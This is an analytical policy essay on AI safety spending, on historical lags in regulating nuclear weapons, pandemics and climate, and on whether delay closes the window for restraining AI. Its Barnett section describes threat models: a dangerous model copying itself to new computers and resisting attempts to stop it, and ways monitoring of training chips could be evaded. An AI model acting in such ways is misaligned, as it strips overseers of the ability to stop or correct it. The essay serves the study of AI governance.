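One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. The largest private funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

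*AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest, lists eleven funders. Its estimates add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives to another. It puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, which is higher than the funder's own figure. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses a stricter definition of AI safety and counts only $220 million for the whole field in 2025. Totals for the same year can therefore differ by a factor of two or more.

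Part of the expected growth is also uncertain. The bulletin attributes $250 million of the 2026 total to the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation promises at least $1 billion over a year in its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), but that money is for medical research and jobs as well as "AI resilience".

Governments and companies also spend money on AI safety. The British science ministry, DSIT, budgeted £66 million for the country's AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year until 2029/30. Spending inside AI companies is harder to determine. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* divides the costs of three developers into computing, staff and other items, with no separate line for safety. The opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) estimates that everyone working on safety might fit on one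 transatlantic flight.

Comparable figures for the other dangers are older or cover less:

| Danger | Spending | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | About $1.8 billion expected in 2026 | Private grants worldwide, some of them paid over several years |
| Pandemics | About $3 billion in 2019 | US government biosecurity |
| Pandemics | $65 million in 2025, over $150 million so far in 2026 | Grants from Coefficient Giving alone |
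| Nuclear war | $10 million | One new group of private donors |
| Climate change | No comparable total | – |

The pandemic figure for 2019 comes from Shulman and Thornley, who say that funding has not grown much since and that much of it does little against the worst pathogens. The nuclear figure comes from *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a post about the work of the donor adviser Longview, and leaves out all government spending on inspectors, diplomats and warhead security. A climate total would depend mostly on what was counted. A wind farm cuts emissions but also produces electricity that customers would have bought anyway, so including its full price would make climate protection look far more expensive than it is.

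The table therefore cannot show which danger is the most neglected overall, but it does show that private donors favour AI. Coefficient Giving commits several times as much to AI as to biosecurity, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86 percent of its 2025 money to AI and 7 percent to biological risks, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Shulman and Thornley's programme instead allocates about thirty dollars to pandemics for every dollar to AI. These priorities can be consistent, because a national monitoring network costs billions to build and run, while AI safety research needs a limited number of specialists.

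All of these sums are small compared with the cost of building AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that companies' investment in data centres and chips is approaching $1 trillion a year. The private grants expected for 2026 come to about 0.2 percent of that.

### Would more money reduce the risk?

Sceptics can object that the most important number in each calculation is an assumption. Shulman and Thornley assume that their programme has a 1-in-1,000 chance of working, and Jones assumes that half of the risk can be removed. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. The probabilities of catastrophe are also largely personal judgements, and any error in them directly affects the result.

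The reply is that a government that spends nothing is also making an assumption, either that the available measures are nearly useless or that the danger is negligible. This is a fair argument for spending some money, but a much weaker one for spending a particular percentage of GDP. It also becomes weaker as the budget grows, because a field can only use money as fast as it finds competent people.

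Chuzeville tries to estimate that limit with a scenario model, which he stresses is not a forecast. In his main scenario, donors want to give 31 times as much in 2028 as in 2025, but the field can responsibly use only about four times as much, or $920 million. Coefficient Giving alone expects to grant more than that in 2026, though it defines the field more broadly and some of its grants cover two or three years. It also says staff time is the main limit on its growth. Either way, the field could not absorb anything close to the $310 billion a year that Jones's 1 percent would require. For now, Jones's model supports rapid growth and training more researchers better than it supports his specific percentages.

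### What a strict law would cost

More research money would not stop companies from racing each other. Jones described the race to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer thinks that if it slows down, the others will build the dangerous system anyway, perhaps less carefully, so they all continue. A law that binds every developer could change that reasoning. Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI runs on to fund safety research, and he compares international control of AI to that of nuclear weapons.

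His spending model cannot be used to determine how strict such a law should be, because it takes the development of AI as given and leaves out what people would lose if a law delayed or prevented new technology. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures and better products, and they count this among the burdens voters would not accept.

For example, suppose a law delays new AI-designed medicines by a year, and 100,000 Americans die whom the medicines would have saved (an invented figure). By Shulman and Thornley's count, cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves 181,500 American lives on average, so a law that did this would be worth the delay. A law that cut the risk by half as much would cause more deaths than it prevented. If the law only required developers to report their safety tests, and this delayed the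 medicines by a single day, about 270 people would die, and the law would need to lower the risk by only about 1 in 660,000 to save as many.

Economists who do include AI's benefits disagree about how much risk to accept. In an earlier paper, Jones considered an AI that would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if the AI also helped people live longer. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online extension of that paper, finds that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

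In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that a benevolent planner choosing for humanity would spend a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction. If the risk could not be brought to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop AI that can replace all human labour. That result reverses only if there is no upper limit to how good life can become as people grow richer, because the gains from a successful AI could then outweigh even the chance of extinction. Legislators who agree on the probability of disaster could therefore still disagree about a ban.

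## When did governments act on nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change?

Governments have already had to choose between acting early and waiting on nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. In each case, a binding rule took effect only after scientists had warned officials, with a delay that ranged from about two years to about fifty.

### Nuclear weapons

In July 1944, a year before the first atomic test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt predicting an arms race. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating international control. Roosevelt and Churchill turned him down. Wide public debate began only after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

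Congress then passed a law within a year. It rejected a first bill, backed by the army, because the bill gave the military too much power, an objection that scientists pressed hard, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. A rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon passed the Senate on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, and President Truman signed it on 1 August. The law moved the atomic programme from the army to a five-member civilian commission, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. Congress acted before it knew how the technology would affect the economy. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* states that the effect of its civilian use "cannot now be determined".

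The early law had a serious flaw. According to Y-12's *USAEC, David Lilienthal and Oak Ridge*, a history from the nuclear plant at Oak Ridge, it began as a plan to share the technology with the world but ended up denying it even to allies. Britain lost access even though it had merged its bomb project into the American one, and Soviet spies had already copied many of the secrets. The flaw was not permanent, because Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, partly to let private companies build reactors.

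International control of nuclear weapons failed in 1946. In March, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a United Nations authority that would own all raw materials for atomic energy and run every plant with a military use. The committee thought inspections alone would not be enough. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no state would gain too much if the scheme collapsed, and the United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

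Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose largely because Congress found him acceptable, presented a harsher version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto, and he wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States revealed anything comparable. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed keeping the veto and requiring countries to destroy their atomic weapons, which only the United States had, within three months of a treaty taking effect.

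The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still veto the proposals in the Security Council. The Department of Energy dates the vote to 31 December in its history and describes the plan as a "dead letter" by early 1947.

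*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets, and any order of steps would have favoured one side. Many American officials also expected the United States to keep its monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. But two science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

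Stalin probably never intended to accept a deal. In August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build the bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers, shows that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. But his foreign minister had suggested it in response to American criticism that the Soviet position left out control, so the approval is weak evidence that either man wanted an agreement.

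The Baruch Plan is therefore a poor example of a policy window that closed because people were too slow. Control would have been technically much easier in 1947, when one country had fewer than 20 bombs, than in 1959, when there were more than 10,000. But if Zaidi and Dafoe are right, the policy window was never really open. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that only radically different historical circumstances could have.

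#### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The nuclear powers negotiated for years but could not agree on inspections. In October 1962, Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to war. Nine months after the crisis ended, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

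The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, so the arms race continued. Governments did not open a complete ban on tests for signature until 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never taken effect.

In 1958, Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, which gave the United States and the Soviet Union a shared reason to stop more countries from getting one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. The other members renounced nuclear weapons, accepted inspections and were promised access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North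 Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other and both saw a benefit in limiting the spread of the bomb. Hatz (2025) summarises their argument in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. If they are right, the passage of time made this agreement easier to reach, though it also ended the chance of a world without national arsenals.

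### Risky biology and pandemics

Molecular biologists acted before anyone was hurt. In 1973, soon after researchers learned to join DNA from different species, a group of scientists warned in a published letter that the new molecules might be hazardous. The following year, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked laboratories worldwide to suspend some kinds of experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated danger.

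The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money. Congress considered bills to cover private companies too but passed none. NIH relaxed the guidelines as experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated.

The dispute over risky experiments resumed in 2011, when two laboratories reported altering bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared such a virus could escape. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories disclosed that they had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, but in October the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

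NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review system for such research. In May 2025, after years of argument over whether COVID-19 had come from a laboratory, President Trump ordered a new suspension. The pause and the suspension both applied to federal funding, so a company could still pay for the same experiment itself.

In 2005, after the SARS epidemic, governments revised the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks. In July 2015, a panel reviewing the response to Ebola in West Africa warned that the World Health Organization (WHO) could not mount a full response to an emergency. After COVID-19 had killed millions of people, governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a new treaty. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025.

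WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it does not bind any country yet. Countries can sign and ratify it only after governments finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products developed from them, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. Rich countries want samples and genetic data quickly, but have resisted making drug companies and other users sign enforceable contracts in return. Poorer countries fear that without such contracts they would hand over the data with no guarantee of getting the vaccines, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*.

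Negotiators failed to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2026. In November they reaffirmed their aim of finishing it by the next assembly, in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). That date would be more than seven years after WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency.

### Climate change

President Johnson's science advisers warned in 1965 that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could change the climate. The subject became a major political issue in the United States only on 23 June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen testified before a Senate committee during a summer of heat and drought. He said he was 99 percent confident that the warming was not a natural variation.

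Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, and the US Senate approved it the same year. Rich countries agreed to try to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the George H. W. Bush administration had refused a binding limit.

Governments planned to set binding limits on emissions at a conference in Kyoto in December 1997. That July, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so a protocol of this kind would clearly fail. The Kyoto Protocol nevertheless set limits only for richer countries. President Clinton never sent it to the Senate, President George W. Bush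 rejected it in 2001, and it took effect without the United States in 2005.

Negotiators of the Paris Agreement (2015) avoided this obstacle by letting each country set its own target. Countries must submit targets and report on their progress, but the agreement does not oblige them to meet the targets. In the final hours, the American delegation insisted on changing one "shall" to "should" so that President Obama could join without a Senate vote. Joining this way also made it easy to leave, and the United States withdrew in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

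### How long each rule took

The table shows the time until each rule took effect, counted both from an early warning and from the event that put the subject on the political agenda.

| Rule | Early warning | Opening event | Took effect | Years from warning | Years from event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Act | Bohr's memorandum, 1944 | Hiroshima, 1945 | 1946 | 2 | 1 |
| Partial test ban | Nehru's appeal, 1954 | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 1963 | 9 | 1 |
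| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Ireland's proposal, 1958 | China's first test, 1964 | 1970 | 11 | 5 |
| NIH guidelines on DNA research | Scientists' letter, 1973 | Asilomar conference, 1975 | 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| US pause on funding risky virus research | Bird flu experiments, 2011 | Laboratory accidents, 2014 | 2014 | 3 | Under 1 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Ebola review, 2015 | COVID-19, 2020 | Not yet | Over 11 so far | Nearly 7 so far |
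| Climate convention | Advisers' report, 1965 | Hansen's testimony, 1988 | 1994 | 28 | 6 |
| Kyoto Protocol | Advisers' report, 1965 | Hansen's testimony, 1988 | 2005 | 39 | 17 |
| Paris Agreement | Advisers' report, 1965 | Hansen's testimony, 1988 | 2016 | 51 | 28 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Someone who doubts that the 1965 report was clear enough to act on could date the climate warning from 1979, when a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated how much doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet. The wait for the convention would then be 15 years instead of 28.

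New rules did not reliably follow disasters. The biologists at Asilomar were not responding to an accident, and the test ban followed a crisis that ended without war. COVID-19 did more damage than any other event in the table, but the treaty it prompted is still not in force.

The fastest rules restricted people who already depended on the government. In 1946, the American atomic programme belonged to the army, so Congress could simply transfer it. NIH could set conditions for scientists because it paid them. There were hardly any biotechnology companies when NIH issued its DNA guidelines; Genentech, one of the first, was two months old. By 1988, in contrast, coal, oil and gas supplied most of the world's energy, and their producers had the money and the allies in Congress to resist new rules. Under the Pandemic Agreement, governments also have to settle what an established drug industry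 owes poorer countries.

This pattern fits the claim that rules are easier to make before an industry grows powerful, but there are other explanations. The two slowest subjects also need nearly every country to agree, and rich and poor countries are divided over them. The test ban needed only three governments, and the funding pause only one. Nine rules, several of them closely linked, are too few to separate the effect of industry from the effect of the number of countries involved.

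Governments that missed a chance to act often got another, but only for a weaker agreement. After the Baruch Plan failed, they could still limit nuclear tests and keep most countries from building a bomb, but nobody has since come close to putting all nuclear weapons under international ownership. After the Kyoto Protocol, they agreed on the Paris Agreement, which doesn't have Kyoto's binding limits on emissions.

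A weaker rule can achieve more than a stricter one that never takes effect or that major countries reject. The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 or more might have them by the 1970s. The Paris Agreement covers China and India, which had no emissions limits under Kyoto. NIH had a better reason for weakening its DNA guidelines, because the danger had turned out to be smaller than scientists first thought.

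### Do these histories apply to AI?

Critics of the nuclear analogy object that a bomb is a narrow kind of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz cites several of these critics, including Klyman and Piliero, who also stress how much AI research happens outside governments. Others point out that software is hard to detect and that experts disagree about AI's risks.

Hatz replies that most researchers do not use the nuclear analogy as a template. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for approaches that would fail, or cite the bold proposals of 1946 to open discussion of equally bold ones today. She argues that differences between the technologies can even be informative for these purposes. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't support predictions about timing. Predicting that AI law will take as long as nuclear law assumes that the two cases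 are alike in whatever set the pace. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the history of the Baruch Plan is in some ways a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

#### Private developers

States funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas companies build most advanced AI. In this respect AI is more like fossil fuels. Congress moved the bomb plants from one government office to another, but no legislature can do that with the leading AI laboratories, and the companies can lobby against proposed laws.

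Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to safety rules within a country, because governments regulate private nuclear power stations and airlines. Hatz finds the research on such rules quite optimistic. One proposal would require AI developers to show that their work keeps certain risks below a set limit, as nuclear operators must. Other researchers want a system for reporting accidents, or liability rules modelled on those of the nuclear industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites building codes and rules on pesticides and seat belts as examples of regulation that supported both innovation and public trust. An AI model would still be harder to inspect than a reactor, because even the model's developers cannot fully explain how it works.

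#### Software that anyone can copy

Nuclear knowledge leaked too. Toby Ord, in a history of the bomb project that Hatz reviews, concludes that even the security at Los Alamos could not keep rivals far behind. He therefore rejects plans to leave AI safety work until a developer has almost finished a powerful system, because competitors would be too close behind for the developer to spend long on safety. But a country that had stolen a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for.

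Several researchers suggest treating AI chips in the same way. Baker, who studied how inspectors verified nuclear treaties, thinks checks on AI could become about as manageable as checks on nuclear weapons if governments focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but they point out that chips are harder to find than nuclear material because they give off no radiation. They add that a trained model can spread as a file, which has no nuclear equivalent.

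Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI, because a virus copies itself and anyone can send its genetic sequence abroad as data. The treaty banning these weapons, in force since 1975, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. This history suggests that AI models would be hard to control after their release.

Software has a precedent too. In 1988, a student named Robert Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. He could not stop it, and within a day it had compromised between 5 and 10 percent of them. According to *The California Report*, the government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses his program had exposed remained.

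#### Speed of change

The NPT took about eleven years from Ireland's first proposal to its entry into force. Even at the slowest rate of progress in training methods that Barnett cites, a training run that needs 100,000 chips at the start of a period that long would need less than one by the end. Nobody knows whether progress will continue for that long, but if an agreement depends on counting chips, governments would probably have to conclude it as quickly as they did the test ban, rather than take as long as they did with the NPT.

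A second difference is that countries may never reach a point where they can stop competing over AI, which could remove the conditions that made the NPT possible. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, so the superpowers could eventually stop competing. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which more AI capability stops being useful. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could still deter one another, because each could sabotage the other's data centres. Governments have not tested that idea, and it would work only if each side could tell how close the other was to a dangerous system.

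#### No agreed test of harm

Everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima. Scientists could measure carbon dioxide in the air and radioactive fallout in milk, so governments knew what to limit. AI's danger has no comparable measure. *The California Report* argues that evidence need not be observed harm, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. But that prediction rests on settled physics, which forecasts about AI lack.

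Under the precautionary principle, governments should not postpone protection against serious or irreversible harm merely because the science is unsettled. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it already obliges states to regulate AI's threat to human survival. They acknowledge that the principle's exact legal meaning is disputed.

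Even if the law imposes a duty to act, that duty does not determine what a government must do. The 1992 climate convention contains the precautionary principle, but five years later the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against the kind of treaty that would have turned the principle into numerical emissions targets.

Asilomar is more encouraging, because the biologists also acted without any measured harm. They sorted experiments by their best guess at the danger, required stricter laboratories for the more dangerous ones, and left NIH free to revise the categories as evidence came in. A government could sort AI models the same way, but it would need another way to enforce the rules, because the biologists relied on NIH for grants, while the largest AI companies raise money from investors and customers.

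## Does waiting make AI harder to regulate?

Biologists agreed on safety rules for joining DNA in the 1970s, when hardly any company used the technique. Climate negotiations began when coal, oil and gas already powered most of the world. Both cases illustrate the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. He wrote that early in a technology's development, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once people can see the need, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming".

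Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He wanted governments to adapt their rules as evidence came in, as Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*.

Late rules have sometimes worked well. The United States required rigorous clinical trials for new medicines only after the drug thalidomide had caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, but those trials have protected patients ever since. In 1959, an airline passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. In recent years, the chance in the United States or the European Union has been about 1 in 29 million. Eguiluz and colleagues credit safety rules for the improvement, though engineers were also building better aircraft.

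In both industries the harm was limited enough for society to learn from it, and regulators could find the manufacturers and stop them selling a dangerous product. Regulating AI late would be harder if either condition did not hold.

### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours restraint. The scheme he wants to keep possible comes from a treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, with whom he has also written about how to halt AI development. It would ban very large training runs but let people keep using existing models.

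The scheme is meant to stop anyone from building a "catastrophically dangerous" model. Barnett's definition covers any model that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. A system that automated AI research might therefore count even if it could not hurt anyone directly.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
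|---|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of chips | Someone defeats the monitoring | Existing chips spread out of sight; new chips come from too many places | – |
| Limits on training stop working | – | Developers train across many small clusters; restrictions on research fail | Training methods become more efficient; new kinds of AI need far less computing |
| Dangerous models exist | – | – | A developer trains one; someone releases one; one spreads on its own |
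| Restraint becomes politically impossible | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody deters violators | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between states change | – |

Regulators could lose track of chips through smuggling, and governments might also hide them. A state that expected a ban could stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Even an honest government would have to convince its rivals that it had no secret stock. Newly made chips are easier to track, because few factories can make them and a new manufacturing process has historically taken decades to mature.

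The limits on training could fail even if inspectors found every large data centre. Developers might learn to train one model across many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors monitor. Governments could lower that size or restrict the memory in each cluster, but they would then have to inspect many more places. They could also restrict research into more efficient training, perhaps by interviewing the relatively few people able to advance it, but that would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

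Barnett puts every pathway in the third group in the worst category because nobody has a reliable way to prove that a model is gone. Developers make many copies during ordinary training, and the largest openly available models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A company could delete every copy it had and still be unable to convince a foreign government that it had done so. If a dangerous model could also copy itself to new computers and resist attempts to stop it, governments might consider shutting down the internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics. Barnett thinks even these measures could fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

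He classes none of the political pathways as almost impossible to reverse. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust, so governments that refuse AI inspections today might accept them later. Of the ten technical pathways, he considers one reversible, four difficult to reverse and five almost impossible.

### How strong is the evidence that the window is closing?

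Barnett's claim that AI chips are concentrated is strongest as a description of the present. It rests on data from Epoch AI and from Pilz and colleagues, and most of the chips are in the United States. But knowing where most chips are does not guarantee control. If the world had 20 million advanced chips (an invented figure) and inspectors could account for 99 percent of them, the other 200,000 would be enough for two training runs of 100,000 chips each. The number of chips in smaller countries is also growing fast.

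Barnett cites estimates of yearly efficiency gains that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. That range is too wide to predict when the technical window will close, but all the estimates imply that developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of performance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also notes this trend and gives the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as an example.

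To see how much the rate matters, suppose that a catastrophically dangerous model would need 100 times the computing power of today's largest training run if developers used today's methods (an invented figure). Suppose too that today's largest run uses 100,000 chips, and that inspectors cannot find a cluster of ten. The California report put the growth in computing power for leading models at about a factor of 4 a year in 2025. If that pace and the rate of efficiency gains both continued, the dates would be:

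| | Efficiency improves 3-fold a year | Efficiency improves 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| The largest developers can train the model | After 1.9 years | After 0.8 years |
| Ten chips are enough to train it | After 12.6 years | After 3.4 years |

In both columns, the largest developers reach that level years before anyone with a small hidden cluster. The most urgent threat to Barnett's scheme is therefore that a known company trains a dangerous model in a known data centre. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people use that model as well as how they train new ones. A government could prevent this without finding every chip in the world. The calculation doesn't show whether 100 is the right multiple, and nobody knows whether more computing power alone would make a model that dangerous.

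Companies already publish capable AI models that nobody can recall, so a dangerous model could spread the same way. None of these models has yet caused a catastrophe, however, and their release doesn't show that a dangerous one is about to spread. How hard a published model is to regulate also depends on how much computing power it needs to run. Some recent systems become more capable when they run for longer. If dangerous abilities required very long runs, a few chips might not be enough, and people might need large clusters, which inspectors can find.

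Because nobody knows when the point of no return will come, Barnett wants governments to act before they have clear signals. That follows only if the downsides of early action are small compared with the harm it might prevent.

### When is it better to act now?

A simple calculation can compare acting now with waiting for proof. It needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that AI proves gravely harmful
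- H, the size of that harm
- C, the cost of acting now
- q, the chance that regulation still works after proof arrives

Assume that an early law prevents the harm entirely. A government that acts now then pays C, whether or not AI would have been dangerous. A government that waits pays nothing unless AI proves harmful. If it does, a late law fails with a chance of 1 − q, and the harm follows. On average, waiting costs p × (1 − q) × H, ignoring the cost of the later rules. Acting now is therefore better when:

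C < p(1 − q)H

In this example, with invented figures, there is a 5 percent chance of a harm of 100 units, and acting now costs 1 unit. The unit could be a trillion dollars or anything else that measures both the harm and the cost.

| Chance that a late law works (q) | Average cost of waiting | Cost of acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 | Act now |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1 | Act now |
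| 80% | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1 | Wait |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | Wait |

The answer changes at 80 percent. Two people who agree that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing grave harm can disagree about a law only because one of them thinks governments could still fix the problem later.

The flipping point moves when the other assumptions change. The table below changes one at a time:

| Assumption changed | Acting now is better if q is below |
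|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Chance of harm is 1% | Never better |
| Chance of harm is 10% | 90% |
| Harm is 1,000 | 98% |
| Acting now costs 0.1 | 98% |
| Acting now costs 4 | 20% |
| An early law has only a 60% chance of working | 67% |
| A late law costs 10, whether or not it works | 90% |

In the second-to-last row, a government whose early law fails can still try again later, with the same chance of success as if it had waited.

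Whether to regulate early depends on the cost of the law as well as the danger. If the chance of harm is 5 percent, a law that costs 0.1 is worth passing unless late regulation is almost certain to work, while a law that costs 4 is worth passing only if late regulation would probably fail. An argument that time is running out can therefore justify registering large training runs without justifying a ban.

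A third choice for governments is to pay for measures that keep later regulation possible. Such a measure is worth p × H times the amount by which it raises q. With the original figures, raising q by 2 percentage points is worth 0.1.

Most of Barnett's recommendations are of this kind. He wants governments to find existing stocks of chips, keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and require developers to report incidents and new abilities. He also suggests chips that work only while their location can be verified, and limits on direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power online instead. He calls the costs relatively small but does not estimate them, and a company or country that did not want a foreign manufacturer's chips to report their location might disagree that the costs are small.

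#### What the sum leaves out

The calculation leaves out any harm done in getting proof, but the proof may be the grave harm itself, as it was with thalidomide. It also assumes that everyone will recognise the proof. Legislators might argue for years about whether AI had caused a particular disaster, and q would fall in the meantime.

Other omissions favour waiting. An early law might delay useful medicines for decades if nobody repealed it, so C could keep growing. A government that waits may also learn enough to write a better law. Forecasters disagree about p by far more than the factor of ten between the second and third rows of the last table, so the sum is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling who is right.

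### Do people learn more by waiting or by using AI?

Whether it is wise to wait for better information depends on where the information comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which many sectors could adopt a new technology while society gradually learns how harmful it is. They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up over time. If the potential damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because a more useful technology would also do more harm if it went wrong. Unregulated companies choose the wrong pace when they do not bear all the damage they cause. A single rule for every sector helps but generally cannot correct the pace.

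The economist Joshua Gans reaches a different recommendation by assuming that regulators discover harms by watching people use AI (*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, 2025). Slower adoption then means slower learning, so faster adoption is generally better in his model, especially if society can reverse it afterwards.

For example, suppose a medical AI makes a dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 uses (an invented figure). If doctors use it 100 times a day, the first mistake will appear after about 100 days on average. If they use it 10,000 times a day, the first mistake will appear after about one day, and the hospitals can then switch it off. Faster adoption reveals the problem sooner, and it need not cause more mistakes if doctors stop using the AI after the first one.

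This reasoning works poorly for the pathways that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. Although a hospital can stop using a program, a government cannot get back every copy of a published model. People also cannot learn from repeated accidents if the first one kills a large share of humanity. Economic Policy's summary of the debate, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, presents Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay as one about non-existential risks. It argues that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it, but makes an exception for those who are "really worried".

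The two models therefore suit different laws. Gans's model is a good argument against delaying ordinary uses of AI that people can stop, such as office and hospital software. It is a much weaker argument against testing a frontier model in a closed laboratory before release, because the tests themselves produce information.

### How much evidence should a law require?

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". It warns that early measures based on limited evidence might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting for stronger evidence might leave society unprepared or even "make mitigation impossible", for instance if AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead.

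The dilemma doesn't apply equally to every risk. The experts consider it well established that AI causes harm through scams, biased decisions and invasions of privacy. They describe the evidence on AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as growing but unclear. Some specialists think these dangers are decades away, while others think they could cause harm across society within months.

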